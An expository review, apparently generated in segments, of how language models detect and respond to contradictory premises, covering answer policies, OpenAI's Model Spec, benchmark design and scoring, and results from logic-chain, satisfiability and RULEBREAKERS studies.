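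After that, people look for an explanation. Johnson-Laird and colleagues describe waiting for a friend, Paolo, who has gone to get the car and should be back shortly. When he still hasn't come after a quarter of an hour, you begin to think that the car wouldn't start. Such explanations are useful, but *Explanatory reasoning*, a summary of research in the same tradition, warns that people who have a plausible explanation may overlook the inconsistency, whether or not the explanation is true. A model that supplies a plausible repair without mentioning the conflict could lead its user to overlook the conflict too.

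### Whether to stop or to guess

A simple policy would be to stop whenever premises conflict, and there is a good case for it. Every yes-or-no answer from contradictory premises has an equally valid argument against it, so a guess depends on which premise the model drops. The user may prefer to drop another. The students in Elio and Pelletier's study disagreed with each other even about three short sentences, so a model's guess will often differ from the user's. Stating the assumption helps, but someone who copies the answer into an email may leave the assumption out.

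A wrong repair can also do great harm. Johnson-Laird and colleagues mention the engineers at Chernobyl, who kept believing that the reactor had not been destroyed even after firemen showed them pieces of graphite, a material found inside it.

However, the policy works badly for ordinary slips. Suppose an email proposes a meeting on "Thursday 9 October 2026", which is a Friday. If the user wants the email in French, the model should translate it and mention the date in one line rather than refuse. If the user wants the meeting in a calendar, the model should ask which day is right, because choosing the wrong one means a missed meeting. A medical note that gives a dose as 5 mg in one place and 50 mg in another is a stronger case for asking, even if 5 mg looks far more likely.

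Many apparent contradictions are only loose speech. "Everyone came to the party, but Tom stayed at home" is inconsistent if "everyone" includes Tom, yet no listener would object. P1 would also be harmless without its first word, because "Mammals live on land" reads as a generalisation that allows exceptions such as whales. A model that flags every such sentence raises false alarms, and users who see enough of them will probably stop reading the warnings, including those about real contradictions.

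A model also couldn't fully apply a policy of stopping at every contradiction, because it can't check everything. Johnson-Laird and colleagues calculate that 100 simple statements, each either true or false, allow $2^{100}$ combinations. In the worst case, a consistency check has to go through all of them, which would take more than 40 quadrillion years at a millionth of a second each. Most real texts are much easier to check.

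When the context clearly points to one way to resolve the contradiction and a mistake would do little harm, the model should by default give its best guess and state its assumption. The more evenly matched the possible resolutions are, the stronger the case for giving a separate answer for each. When a mistake would be serious and the user is there to reply, the model should ask. It should stop if it can do none of these, or if the user has asked only whether the premises are consistent. In nearly all of these cases, it should also point out the conflict, which usually takes one sentence.

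The whale question is unusual when the user adds "using only these premises", because that instruction rules out the context that would favour one repair. The model then has no basis for a best guess, and the case for abstaining is strongest.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes an example about conflicting instructions. A developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. In the approved reply, the model explains that it can't answer in miles and gives the distance in kilometres. OpenAI marks two other replies as violations. It labels a bare refusal "Not helpful", and it considers giving the distance in kilometres without comment misleading because the reply doesn't mention the conflict.

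Conflicting instructions differ from conflicting premises in that OpenAI's scheme ranks the developer above the user, which determines the instruction the model should follow, while P1 to P4 have no ranking. But OpenAI's reasons would also apply to conflicting premises. Answering "yes" about Moby without mentioning the conflict hides something the user would want to know, and "Sorry, I can't help with that" gives the user neither an answer nor an explanation.

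Two headings in the document apply more directly: "Highlight possible misalignments" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", both listed by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Both are guidelines, the document's lowest level of authority, and OpenAI explains that users and developers can override much of the document. A user who asks for a one-word answer could therefore get one. That is reasonable for a trivia question but awkward for a reasoning test that demands "yes" or "no" and then penalises the model for not mentioning the conflict.

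OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the update clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This guidance applies directly to version (a), where P1 is false and nothing contradicts it. It helps less with P1 to P4, because the contradiction alone doesn't show which premise is false.

The document describes an aim that models may fall short of. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the document a "north star" and presents tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it.

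## How test items are built and scored

To test how a model handles contradictory premises, researchers need a rule for scoring replies and test items that are certain to contain a contradiction. Recent benchmarks use such different scoring rules that the same reply can be correct in one and wrong in another.

### Building an item

Test writers usually start with a valid argument and add a statement that conflicts with it. For example, "All mammals live on land," "All whales are mammals" and "Moby is a whale" together imply that Moby lives on land. The writer can deny that conclusion or an earlier step in the argument. This choice determines how many inferences a reader has to make before two statements directly contradict each other.

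| Statement added to P1, P2 and P4 | Inferences needed |
|---|---|
| "Moby is not a whale" | 0 |
| "Moby is not a mammal" | 1 |
| "Moby does not live on land" | 2 |
| "No whale lives on land" (P3) | 3 |

A derived contradiction is one that appears only after at least one inference. The test writer also decides where to put the added statement, how much irrelevant text to include, whether to use familiar words, and which answers to allow.

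Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, build their items from random symbols. An item made by their recipe might read:

"If KRV then TOF. If TOF then WEX. If WEX then JUD. If JUD then PAZ. If PAZ then MIB. If QOL then SEN. KRV holds. WEX is false. Is MIB true? Answer True, False or Indeterminate."

Five of the rules form a chain from KRV to MIB, and the rule about QOL is irrelevant. WEX follows from KRV in two steps, so "WEX is false" creates a contradiction. Islam and colleagues deny a symbol in the middle of the chain so that a model can't find the conflict just by comparing the denial with the question. They put the denial before or after the chain and include between 1 and 128 irrelevant rules. They chose random symbols because an earlier version used letters in alphabetical order, which revealed the order of the chain.

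With similar settings, the whale item would be: "All mammals live on land. All whales are mammals. Rex is a brown dog. Moby is a whale. No whale lives on land. Does Moby live on land? Answer True, False or Indeterminate."

A model may reply "False" to the whale item simply because its training data included where whales live. Using random symbols prevents that, but they are very different from ordinary text, and Islam and colleagues warn against treating their results as predictions about reasoning in natural language.

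Some contradictions need familiar words. The earlier one about Anne and Stockholm, for example, depends on knowing that Stockholm is in Sweden. Chan and colleagues therefore asked each model to complete sentences such as "Stockholm is in" and removed 20 cities for which at least one model did not give the expected answer.

Some repairs of the whale premises imply that Moby lives on land and others imply that it doesn't, but no repair of the symbol premises makes MIB false. Dropping "WEX is false" makes MIB true, while dropping "KRV holds" or either of the first two rules leaves MIB undecided. The right answer is therefore "True" under the "Argued" rule for reasoning from consistent parts. An author who wants the premises to support both answers could replace "WEX is false" with "If TOF then MIB is false", which serves the same purpose as P3.

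Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, took ordinary mathematics problems and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 insert contradictions. In one kind of item, GPT-4.1 keeps a premise and adds an altered copy of it. For example, George has 18 pens, Timothy has both three times and twice as many as George, and Sarah has half as many as Timothy, so Sarah has either 27 or 18. In a harder kind, GPT-4.1 works out something the premises imply and inserts a statement that contradicts it. For example, Maryam raises $400 more than Sarah for a carnival, but also raises less than Sarah.

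This produces natural-sounding problems, but some are doubtful as test items. In one, Sarah spends $300 on books that cost $15 each and divides them equally among her four children, and an inserted sentence gives all the prices in euros. DeepSeek V3 answered that each child gets five books. Li and colleagues present this as a failure because the reply doesn't mention the conflict. But the answer is five in either currency, and the user asked only about the number of books.

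### Five ways to mark a reply

Islam and colleagues accept only "Indeterminate" as correct when the premises conflict. Their scoring program removes the reasoning trace and reads the last answer word in what remains, so an explanation has no effect on the score. They describe "Indeterminate" as a way to record abstention, not as the verdict of classical logic. But it is also the natural answer when consistent premises don't settle a question, so a model that gives it may have detected the conflict or may have just treated the premises as incomplete.

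*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) accepts only "False" as the answer to every question about contradictory premises. In its main example, Anne is green or blue, and a set of rules implies that she is cold, rough, young and nice whichever colour she is. The paper then adds the premise that Anne is not cold or not nice. This contradicts the other premises, so the correct answer to all four questions changes from "True" to "False".

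By the same rule, "Moby lives on land" and "Moby does not live on land" would both be false. That makes sense only if "False" means "I don't accept this conclusion". Bao and colleagues also use "False" for a statement that doesn't follow from consistent premises, so the label covers contradictory premises, refuted statements and missing information. A model could give four correct answers about Anne by overlooking the sentence "Anne is green or blue", because none of the four conclusions follows without it.

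In their main experiment, Chan and colleagues give the model a conclusion to accept or reject. In another, the model must supply its own conclusion or reply "Nothing follows", which is the correct answer when the premises conflict. They wanted to know whether models reason as people do, and they cite a psychological study whose participants answered "Nothing follows" to similar problems.

Li and colleagues let the model reply freely. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, then judges whether the reply contains a valid critique, which must identify a specific flaw in the premises and explain it. The reply may still answer the question. In one item, a girl's name has six letters, and her sister's name is said to have both five letters and four more than half of six, which is seven. DeepSeek V3 pointed out the inconsistency and then answered 11, the sum of six and five, and its reply counted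 as a success. This rule comes closest to measuring whether the user receives a warning, but it depends on the judge's accuracy, and o3-mini was also one of the 15 models tested.

None of these four benchmarks offers an answer that means "the premises are inconsistent". A test author could add one as a fifth method. A model's choice of that answer would be easy to interpret, but including it hints that some premises may conflict.

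Suppose three models receive P1 to P4 and the statement "Moby lives on land". The table shows how their replies are scored under each rule. For the explicit option, only the final answer is scored.

| Correct answer | "P1 to P4 conflict. I'm treating P1 as the mistake, so: False." | "False." | "Indeterminate." |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Indeterminate" (Islam and colleagues) | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
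| "False" (Bao and colleagues) | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| "Nothing follows" (Chan and colleagues) | No credit | No credit | No credit |
| A valid critique (Li and colleagues) | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| An explicit "Inconsistent" option | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The model tells the user that the premises conflict only in the long reply, and only the judging model scores that reply higher than a bare "False". The explicit option would also score it higher if the test asked separately whether the premises are consistent and what the model concludes about Moby.

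### Constant answers

In the benchmark by Islam and colleagues, the answer to every consistent item is "True" and the answer to every contradictory item is "Indeterminate". A program that always printed "True" would therefore score 1.000 on plain chains and on chains with irrelevant rules, and 0.000 on contradictions.

Several of the instruction-tuned models, which answer without a long reasoning trace, have almost exactly those scores. They may have followed the chain and ignored the denial, or they may just favour the word "True". Microsoft's Phi-4-mini got 4 of 20 consistent items wrong when there were 128 irrelevant rules, which is some evidence that not all of them answer "True" automatically. But a weaker preference for "True" would still raise scores on the consistent items and lower them on the contradictory ones. Islam and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for balanced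 answers.

The benchmark by Bao and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because a program that always printed "False" would score 1.000 on the contradictory items. Random guessing would get half of the questions right, but all four questions about Anne only once in 16 attempts. Bao and colleagues normally count an item as correct only if every answer in it is correct, yet they describe GPT-4o's score of 56.0% as a share of 800 separate questions. On that count, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, and its score is not directly comparable with the zeros that three smaller models received for whole items.

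Chan and colleagues found that when models had to supply their own conclusions, Mistral-7B strongly tended to reply "Nothing follows". It therefore scored almost perfectly on contradictory premises but badly on consistent ones. Without the consistent items, it would have seemed excellent at detecting contradictions.

Li and colleagues' judge looks for the specific flaw in each problem, so a model could not earn a high score by repeating one fixed sentence. However, a model that objected to every problem would lose no points, because Li and colleagues used the replies to the original, consistent problems only to compare length.

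### Control items

A control item has much the same wording and length as a contradictory item, but its premises are consistent. Chan and colleagues make theirs by changing the country or category. For example, "If Anne is in France, then she is not in Paris" conflicts with "Anne is in Paris", but replacing France with Germany removes the conflict. A model gets credit for a pair only if it rejects the conclusion "Anne is not in France" and accepts "Anne is not in Germany". Always giving the same answer therefore scores zero, and random guessing scores 25%.

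These pairs still can't show why a model answers "no", because "no" is the right answer whenever a conclusion doesn't follow. A fuller set would include premises that entail the statement in question, premises that refute it, premises that leave it undetermined, and premises that contradict each other. The whale example can supply all four. Each item below contains "All whales are mammals", "Moby is a whale", the premise at the start of its row and the premise at the top of its column. The question is always whether Moby lives on land.

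| | No fish lives on land | No whale lives on land |
|---|---|---|
| **All mammals live on land** | Entailed: yes | Inconsistent |
| **All cats live on land** | Undetermined | Refuted: no |

Every sentence in the inconsistent item also appears in a consistent item, so a model cannot identify the inconsistent item from any single sentence. If the model can choose between "yes", "no", "undetermined" and "inconsistent", it scores 25% by always giving the same answer.

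For detecting contradictions, a better measure than overall accuracy is the hit rate $H$ minus the false-alarm rate $F$:

$$H - F = \frac{\text{inconsistent items flagged}}{\text{all inconsistent items}} - \frac{\text{consistent items flagged}}{\text{all consistent items}}$$

A perfect model scores 1. A model that flags everything scores $1 - 1 = 0$, and one that flags nothing scores $0 - 0 = 0$. A model that flags 30% of items at random also scores about 0, because it would flag roughly 30% of each group.

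Suppose two models each receive 100 items of each kind:

| Items flagged as inconsistent | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 90 | 60 |
| Entailed | 15 | 5 |
| Refuted | 40 | 5 |
| Undetermined | 95 | 5 |
| $H - F$ | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 |

Model A would rank first on a test with only contradictory items, but Model B is better at telling contradictory premises from consistent ones. Model A labels undetermined items "inconsistent" even more often than contradictory ones, so it probably uses that label whenever it can't reach an answer. Using only entailed items as controls would largely hide this problem, because Model A would score $0.90 - 0.15 = 0.75$.

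The results of Chan and colleagues include a similar case if we count rejecting a conclusion as a flag. When they added an instruction to take factual knowledge into account, Meta's Llama 3 8B rejected the conclusion in 84.1% of contradictory items, up from 73.6%. But it also rejected 31.8% of the conclusions that followed from consistent premises, up from 13.5%. $H - F$ fell from 0.60 to 0.52, so the instruction appears to help only if we look at the contradictory items alone.

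The measure gives the hit rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight, which may not suit a real application. If 10 out of 1,000 documents contained a contradiction, Model B would find 6 of them and raise about 50 false alarms. Researchers should therefore publish both rates as well as the difference between them.

$H - F$ also doesn't measure whether the model found the right conflict. This is easier to check with constructed items, because the writer knows which premises cause the contradiction. The writer can ask the model to list those premises and check the list without a judging model. For the whale item with the sentence about Rex, the correct list is P1 to P4, without the Rex sentence.

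### Prompts that don't mention conflicts

Islam and colleagues' prompt begins "You are a flawless logical reasoning engine" and restricts the model to the rules provided. The model must answer True, False or Indeterminate, but the prompt includes no instructions for conflicting rules. A model could detect the contradiction and still answer "True", because the chain supports that answer and classical logic permits it. Islam and colleagues accept that a reply may reflect how a model interprets the labels, as well as its ability to find contradictions. They also limited the instruction-tuned models to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which left little room to work through the chain before answering. The reasoning models had thousands of tokens.

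Chan and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with questions such as "Do the Premises entail the Conclusion?", because in classical logic the answer is "yes" for their contradictory items. They partly addressed this by also asking whether the conclusion "follows from" the premises and whether the premises "support" it, among other wordings. No wording was consistently best or worst across the seven models.

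A good reason to leave out instructions about conflicts is that users rarely provide them. Someone who pastes two inconsistent reports into a chatbot probably doesn't know they conflict. If the model can reply freely, a prompt without these instructions is a fair test of whether it warns of the conflict without being asked. If it has to choose from a short list of words, its answer depends partly on how it interprets those words.

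Li and colleagues gave the models each flawed problem with and without the instruction "Check if there are any errors in the question's premises before answering." All 15 models reported more flaws with the instruction. Because the judge credits only specific flaws, most of the extra reports are probably genuine. But Li and colleagues didn't add the instruction to the consistent problems, so they didn't measure how many false alarms it causes.

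A more informative test would use the same four kinds of item with three prompts. The first would contain only the question about Moby, the second would add "If the premises conflict, say so instead of answering", and the third would contain the question of whether the premises are consistent. If a model answers the consistency question correctly but answers "yes" about Moby despite the added instruction, it can find the conflict but doesn't act on it. If it follows the instruction but gives no warning under the first prompt, it can find and report the conflict but doesn't do so without being told to.

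## Contradictions that must be derived

Some contradictions are stated directly. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gives an example with two premises, that John is taller than Mary and that Mary is taller than John, followed by the question of who is taller. Three small models, from Microsoft, Google and Meta, all answered "John", although they only had to compare two neighbouring sentences to find the conflict.

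A contradiction inside a chain of rules takes more work to find. In the item about random symbols, the rules lead from KRV through WEX to MIB, and the question is whether MIB is true. A reader has to derive WEX from KRV and the first two rules, then notice that another sentence contradicts it.

Answering the question doesn't require that last step. Getting from KRV to MIB takes one fact and five rules, and "WEX is false" is not among them. A model that skips statements it doesn't need will skip this one, along with the equally irrelevant rule about QOL. Working backwards from MIB to KRV doesn't use it either. A model can therefore follow the chain correctly, including the step through WEX, and never check whether anything contradicts WEX.

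Counting inferences is one way to measure how deeply a contradiction is buried. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) uses another measure for logic puzzles, the smallest number of clues that together rule out a claim:

$$\min_k(a) = \min\{|S| : S \subseteq C,\ S \cup \{a\} \text{ is unsatisfiable}\}$$

Here $C$ is the set of clues, $a$ is the claim, and "unsatisfiable" means inconsistent. The number is 3 for "WEX is false", because ruling it out takes KRV and the first two rules. Given P1, P2 and P4, the number is 1 for "Moby is not a whale", 2 for "Moby is not a mammal" and 3 for "Moby does not live on land". It is also 3 for "No whale lives on land", which takes one more inference to rule out but no more premises. Comparing sentences two at a time finds only the conflicts for which the number is 1.

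In the worst case, the contradiction involves every premise. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat each report shaking hands with exactly one of the other two. Any two of these reports can be true, but not all three. Each handshake adds one to two people's counts, so the counts must sum to an even number, but the reported counts sum to three. Logicians call large puzzles of this kind Tseitin formulas. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds them difficult for both language models and conventional solvers, because no particular subset of the premises contains the contradiction.

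### The Logic Chain Breaking Point

Islam and colleagues tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Seven were instruction-tuned models and nine were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The benchmark has three parts:

- clean chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 rules;
- chains of four rules mixed with 1 to 128 irrelevant rules;
- chains of five rules, also mixed with irrelevant rules, with a contradiction like the one about WEX.

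Long chains had little effect on accuracy. All seven instruction-tuned models answered every 128-rule item correctly. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 0.700 at that length and DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 0.850, while the other seven scored at least 0.95. Irrelevant rules had a slightly larger effect. Most models still did well with 32 of them, and the lowest score was 0.650, by DeepSeek-R1 14B with 64.

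The contradictory items had very different results. Each interval in the table is the range of true accuracies reasonably consistent with the score, given the number of items.

| Model | Items counted | Accuracy on contradictions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| gpt-oss 20B | 40 | 0.725 | 0.57–0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40 | 0.725 | 0.57–0.84 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (smaller computer) | 7 | 0.714 | 0.36–0.92 |
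| Gemma 4 E2B | 40 | 0.675 | 0.52–0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40 | 0.625 | 0.47–0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 40 | 0.525 | 0.38–0.67 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (larger computer) | 40 | 0.475 | 0.33–0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40 | 0.425 | 0.29–0.58 |
| Gemma 4 12B QAT | 40 | 0.075 | 0.03–0.20 |
| **Instruction-tuned models** | | | |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 320 | 0.003 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 320 | 0.000 | 0.00–0.01 |
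| Five smaller models, each | 40 | 0.000 | 0.00–0.09 |

The instruction-tuned models usually followed the chain and answered "True", though they may just have favoured that word.

The reasoning models' scores are easier to interpret. All nine got at least 95% of the consistent items right when the problem had a four-rule chain and one irrelevant rule, so they rarely answered "Indeterminate" when a short chain was sound. Most of them often gave that answer when the chain contained a contradiction. However, none of the consistent items included a denial, so a model that answered "Indeterminate" whenever the premises included the words "is false" would score just as well. Replacing "WEX is false" with "SEN is false" would test for this. The new item would have the same form and length, but its premises would be consistent and MIB would still follow.

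How well a model followed chains didn't predict how well it found contradictions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored worst on the longest clean chains but tied for the best score on contradictions.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split in 18 small models. Seven found no contradictions, five found fewer than 1%, and only two found at least half. A one-billion-parameter Llama model got all 2,053 items about transitive chains right and all 4,957 items in two contradiction categories wrong. These samples are much larger than those of Islam and colleagues, but a strong preference for one answer could also produce this pattern.

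The Logic Chain study gave each model 20 items with the contradiction at the start and 20 with it at the end, too few to rank the reasoning models reliably. Islam and colleagues warn against ranking gpt-oss 20B, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus because the models' intervals overlap. On the smaller computer, 33 of the 40 Phi-4 trials ran out of space for text, so its score there comes from only seven items.

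A more serious limitation is that, to save time, the researchers stopped adding irrelevant rules once a model's accuracy fell below 0.95. On contradictions, every model fell below that mark at the first setting, so 14 of the 16 were tested only on items with a single irrelevant rule. The two large instruction-tuned models went through all eight settings and gave one correct answer in 640 items. The study therefore doesn't show how well a reasoning model would find the contradiction among 128 irrelevant rules, which would be closer to searching a long document.

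The 128-token limit for instruction-tuned models may matter less than it seems. Their replies almost never reached it, probably because the prompt asked for a one-word final answer and they gave one without working through the rules. Two versions of Google's Gemma 4 12B allow a rough comparison. The instruction-tuned version, limited to 128 tokens, scored 0.000, and the reasoning version, allowed up to 6,144, scored 0.075. Here, at least, a much higher limit helped very little. A fairer test would ask the instruction-tuned models to write out each step and give them enough tokens to do it.

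Islam and colleagues didn't test any closed frontier models, such as those from OpenAI or Anthropic. The largest model they tested has 27 billion parameters.

### Whether the contradiction comes first or last

For six of the reasoning models, Islam and colleagues give separate scores for items with the denial before the rules and after them:

| Model | Denial first | Denial last |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.55 | 0.90 |
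| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 4 12B QAT | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Four models did clearly better with the denial last. For gpt-oss 20B and Gemma 4 12B QAT, the difference was one item out of 20. DeepSeek-R1 14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, on the larger computer, did better with the denial first.

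The larger gaps are hard to dismiss as noise. Three of them are seven items out of 20, and by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, each would arise only about 3% to 5% of the time if placement made no difference. But two models showed the opposite pattern, so the results don't show that later contradictions are easier to find in general. The four models that did better with the contradiction in the last position are also all small, and Islam and colleagues ran the small and large reasoning models with different software.

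It is also unclear why the placement matters. A denial at the end comes after the chain and is close to the question, and either could explain the effect. Forgetting over a long distance is an unlikely cause, because these items had only eight statements. Some models may treat a later statement as a correction of an earlier one. Adding irrelevant rules between the denial and the question would help separate these explanations, but the reasoning models were never given such items because of early stopping.

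### An ordering test with "inconsistent" as an answer

In the Logic Chain study, a model had no way to answer that the premises conflict. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) allowed this answer in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*. They described the relative positions of places on an imaginary map, asked for the direction from one place to another, and told the models to answer "INCONSISTENT" if they found contradictory information.

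A three-place item of this kind might put B five units east of A, C three units east of B, and A four units east of C. Anyone who went from A to B to C and back to A would move 12 units east and end up at the start, which is impossible. But a reader who goes from A through B and stops at C can easily answer the question "Where is C from A?" with "east". As with MIB, the model can answer without using the statement that creates the contradiction.

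Lin and colleagues gave 20 relations for each map of 20 places, so finding the conflict could take a long series of additions. The next table compares each model's success rate with its error rate in a separate test with consistent relations.

| Model | Contradictions reported | Errors on consistent maps (east–west / north–south) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 99.0% | 0% / 3% |
| o1-mini | 91.3% | 6% / 6% |
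| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.4% | 27% / 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 41.3% | 55% / 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.2% | 81% / 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 31.1% | 80% / 73% |
| Qwen2-7B | 21.8% | 74% / 84% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 73% / 72% |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 12.4% | 83% / 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.5% | 76% / 77% |

The four best models rank in the same order in both columns. This suggests that many of the failures occur because a model that can't combine the relations correctly is unlikely to notice that they contradict each other. GPT-4o's 15% therefore reflects a different weakness from the zeros in the Logic Chain study, where the models followed consistent chains perfectly. Many of the error rates are well above the 50% expected from guessing, so some models may have reversed the directions or given answers in the wrong form.

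Lin and colleagues report 380 samples, which is also the number of ordered pairs that 20 places have (20 × 19). The samples may therefore all be questions about a single contradictory map, in which case the results might not carry over to other maps. Lin and colleagues also don't report how often the models answered "INCONSISTENT" about consistent maps when given that option.

The prompt warned the models that the relations might conflict, so o4-mini's 99% shows only that it could find these contradictions when told to watch for them. The warning was not enough for weaker models. The two small DeepSeek-R1-Distill models did worse here than in the Logic Chain study, where they had no such option. This is probably because following 20 measured relations is harder than following five rules.

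Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, measured what such an option changes. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b on problems such as matching workers to employers according to everyone's preferences. Under the strictest version, called super-stability, a matching fails if a worker and an employer who aren't matched to each other like each other at least as much as their current matches. If two workers and two employers are all indifferent between their options, every possible matching fails, because any worker and employer who aren't matched to each other break the rule.

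When the prompt told models to return nothing if no solution existed, they recognised more of the impossible problems, but they also declared more solvable problems impossible. The improvement therefore came partly from models answering "no solution" more often, whether or not the problem was solvable.

When models instead chose from a list of ready-made solutions, no model picked "none of the above" if a valid solution was listed, but they picked it too rarely if there was none. Such an option can therefore cause false alarms in one format and be underused in another, so a test author can't correct for its effect with a fixed adjustment.

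### Puzzles without a solution

A puzzle with no solution is another form of derived contradiction, because its rules can't all hold at once. Researchers often build such puzzles from clauses like "A or B or not C" and ask whether any assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies all of them. A single satisfying assignment proves that a solution exists, but to prove that none exists, a solver must rule out every assignment, and with 25 variables there are more than 33 million.

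Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models and found that most tended to call every formula satisfiable. The researchers therefore made pairs of formulas that differed by one small edit, with one satisfiable and the other not. A model got credit only if it judged both correctly, so random guessing would score 0.25.

On formulas with three variables in each clause and 25 variables in total, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.79, while models without reasoning training typically scored below 0.2. GPT-5's score fell to 0.35 at 50 variables, but that figure is very uncertain because only about 20% of its runs finished.

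GPT-5 did much better on clauses with two variables, where it still performed strongly at 50. These problems resemble the Logic Chain items, because "A or B" means both "if not A, then B" and "if not B, then A". A solver can find any contradiction by following chains of these rules, and GPT-5 can evidently do this when asked whether a contradiction exists. Three-variable clauses also require it to consider alternatives and abandon those that fail.

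*The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) examines how models go wrong on such formulas. Meta's Llama 3 70B had an accuracy of 0.526 on satisfiable formulas and 0.159 on unsatisfiable ones. In 80% of its completed replies to the unsatisfiable formulas, it claimed that a solution existed. In the written reasoning behind such false claims, models spent more time checking individual assignments and less time looking for a contradiction, which would have proved that there was no solution.

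Newer models have done better on easier puzzles. In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models problems about graphs, schedules and number patterns and asked them to solve each one or report that no solution exists. A conventional solver had established the right answers. The easier set contains 60 impossible problems. Without tools, GPT-5.5 recognised 95% of these, Claude Opus 4.7 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 88%, compared with 52% for Llama 3.3 70B. These scores may slightly overstate the models' ability, because 36 of the 60 come from three problem types with no solvable examples in the set. One of these types is the well-known pigeonhole problem, which a model could recognise without working through it.

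Pati and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended reasoning on the harder set, and it recognised only 16.8% of the 101 impossible problems. It judged about 220 of the 228 solvable problems to be solvable, so it was strongly biased towards answering that a solution exists, much like the older models on formulas.

GPT-5.5 failed in a different way. It gave the wrong verdict on whether a solution exists for only 10 of the 329 hard problems, which include both solvable and impossible ones, so it claimed a solution to at most 10 of the impossible ones. Another 55 replies ran out of space. Claude Opus 4.7 gave 12 wrong verdicts and ran out of space 128 times. An unfinished answer is a smaller problem for the user than an invented solution. Scores on this set are also low partly because Pati and colleagues included only problems that at least one of six leading models had failed.

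As of early October 2026, there seem to be no published results on unsatisfiable puzzles for the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and none on the Logic Chain items for any frontier model. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports October tests of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol on sudoku, a snowflake-shaped variant and mazes. The models solved the hard snowflake puzzles almost every time, usually in under a minute. But every puzzle in those tests had a solution, so always assuming that one existed would not have lowered a model's score.

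## Contradictions that depend on what words mean

Without its second premise, the whale example has three left: all mammals live on land (P1), no whale lives on land (P3), and Moby is a whale (P4). Their logical form allows all three to be true, as they could be if whales were fish. But a reader who knows that whales are mammals supplies the missing premise and reaches the same contradiction.

Ordinary text probably contains many contradictions like this, because writers leave out what they expect readers to know. To find one, a model has to use its knowledge of the world. Many reasoning tests give higher scores to models that ignore that knowledge, so a model that does well on them might be worse at finding such contradictions.

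### The RULEBREAKERS items

Suppose Anne is either in Stockholm or in Germany, and she is not in Germany. Then she is in Stockholm. If we replace Germany with Sweden, the argument keeps its form, but its premises become the contradictory ones discussed earlier.

Chan and colleagues built RULEBREAKERS from pairs of this kind. Some use "if" instead of "or". In one item, the first premise is "If Lív caught some kind of bird, then she did not catch a goose", and the second is that Lív caught a goose. The formal rule modus tollens gives the conclusion that she caught no bird, which contradicts the second premise because a goose is a bird. In the item's consistent counterpart, "insect" replaces "bird", and the conclusion that Lív caught no insect is correct.

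Neither premise about Lív is odd by itself. The first would be true if she caught a duck, and the second if she caught a goose. Version (a) of the whale argument is different because one of its premises, "All mammals live on land", is plainly false.

The items about cities are less clear-cut, because geese are birds by definition, but borders can move and place names repeat. "If Anne is in France, then she is not in Paris" is consistent with "Anne is in Paris" if she is in Paris, Texas. That reading could justify a model in accepting the conclusion "Anne is not in France", though it would be a strange way to read the sentence.

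The full set has 12,800 conflicting arguments and 12,800 consistent ones. Chan and colleagues generated them from 183 country-capital pairs and 91 pairs such as goose and bird or trumpet and brass instrument, varying the verbs and first names. They put each argument to the models in ten wordings and asked whether the conclusion follows. The correct answer is "no" when the premises conflict and "yes" when they don't.

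| Model | Correct on conflicting premises | Correct on consistent premises | Both items of a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73.6% | 86.5% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49.7% | 100.0% | 49.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3% | 91.0% | 47.6% |
| Phi-3-medium | 38.2% | 89.6% | 29.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 21.1% | 99.7% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.1% | 100.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7.1% | 100.0% | 7.1% |

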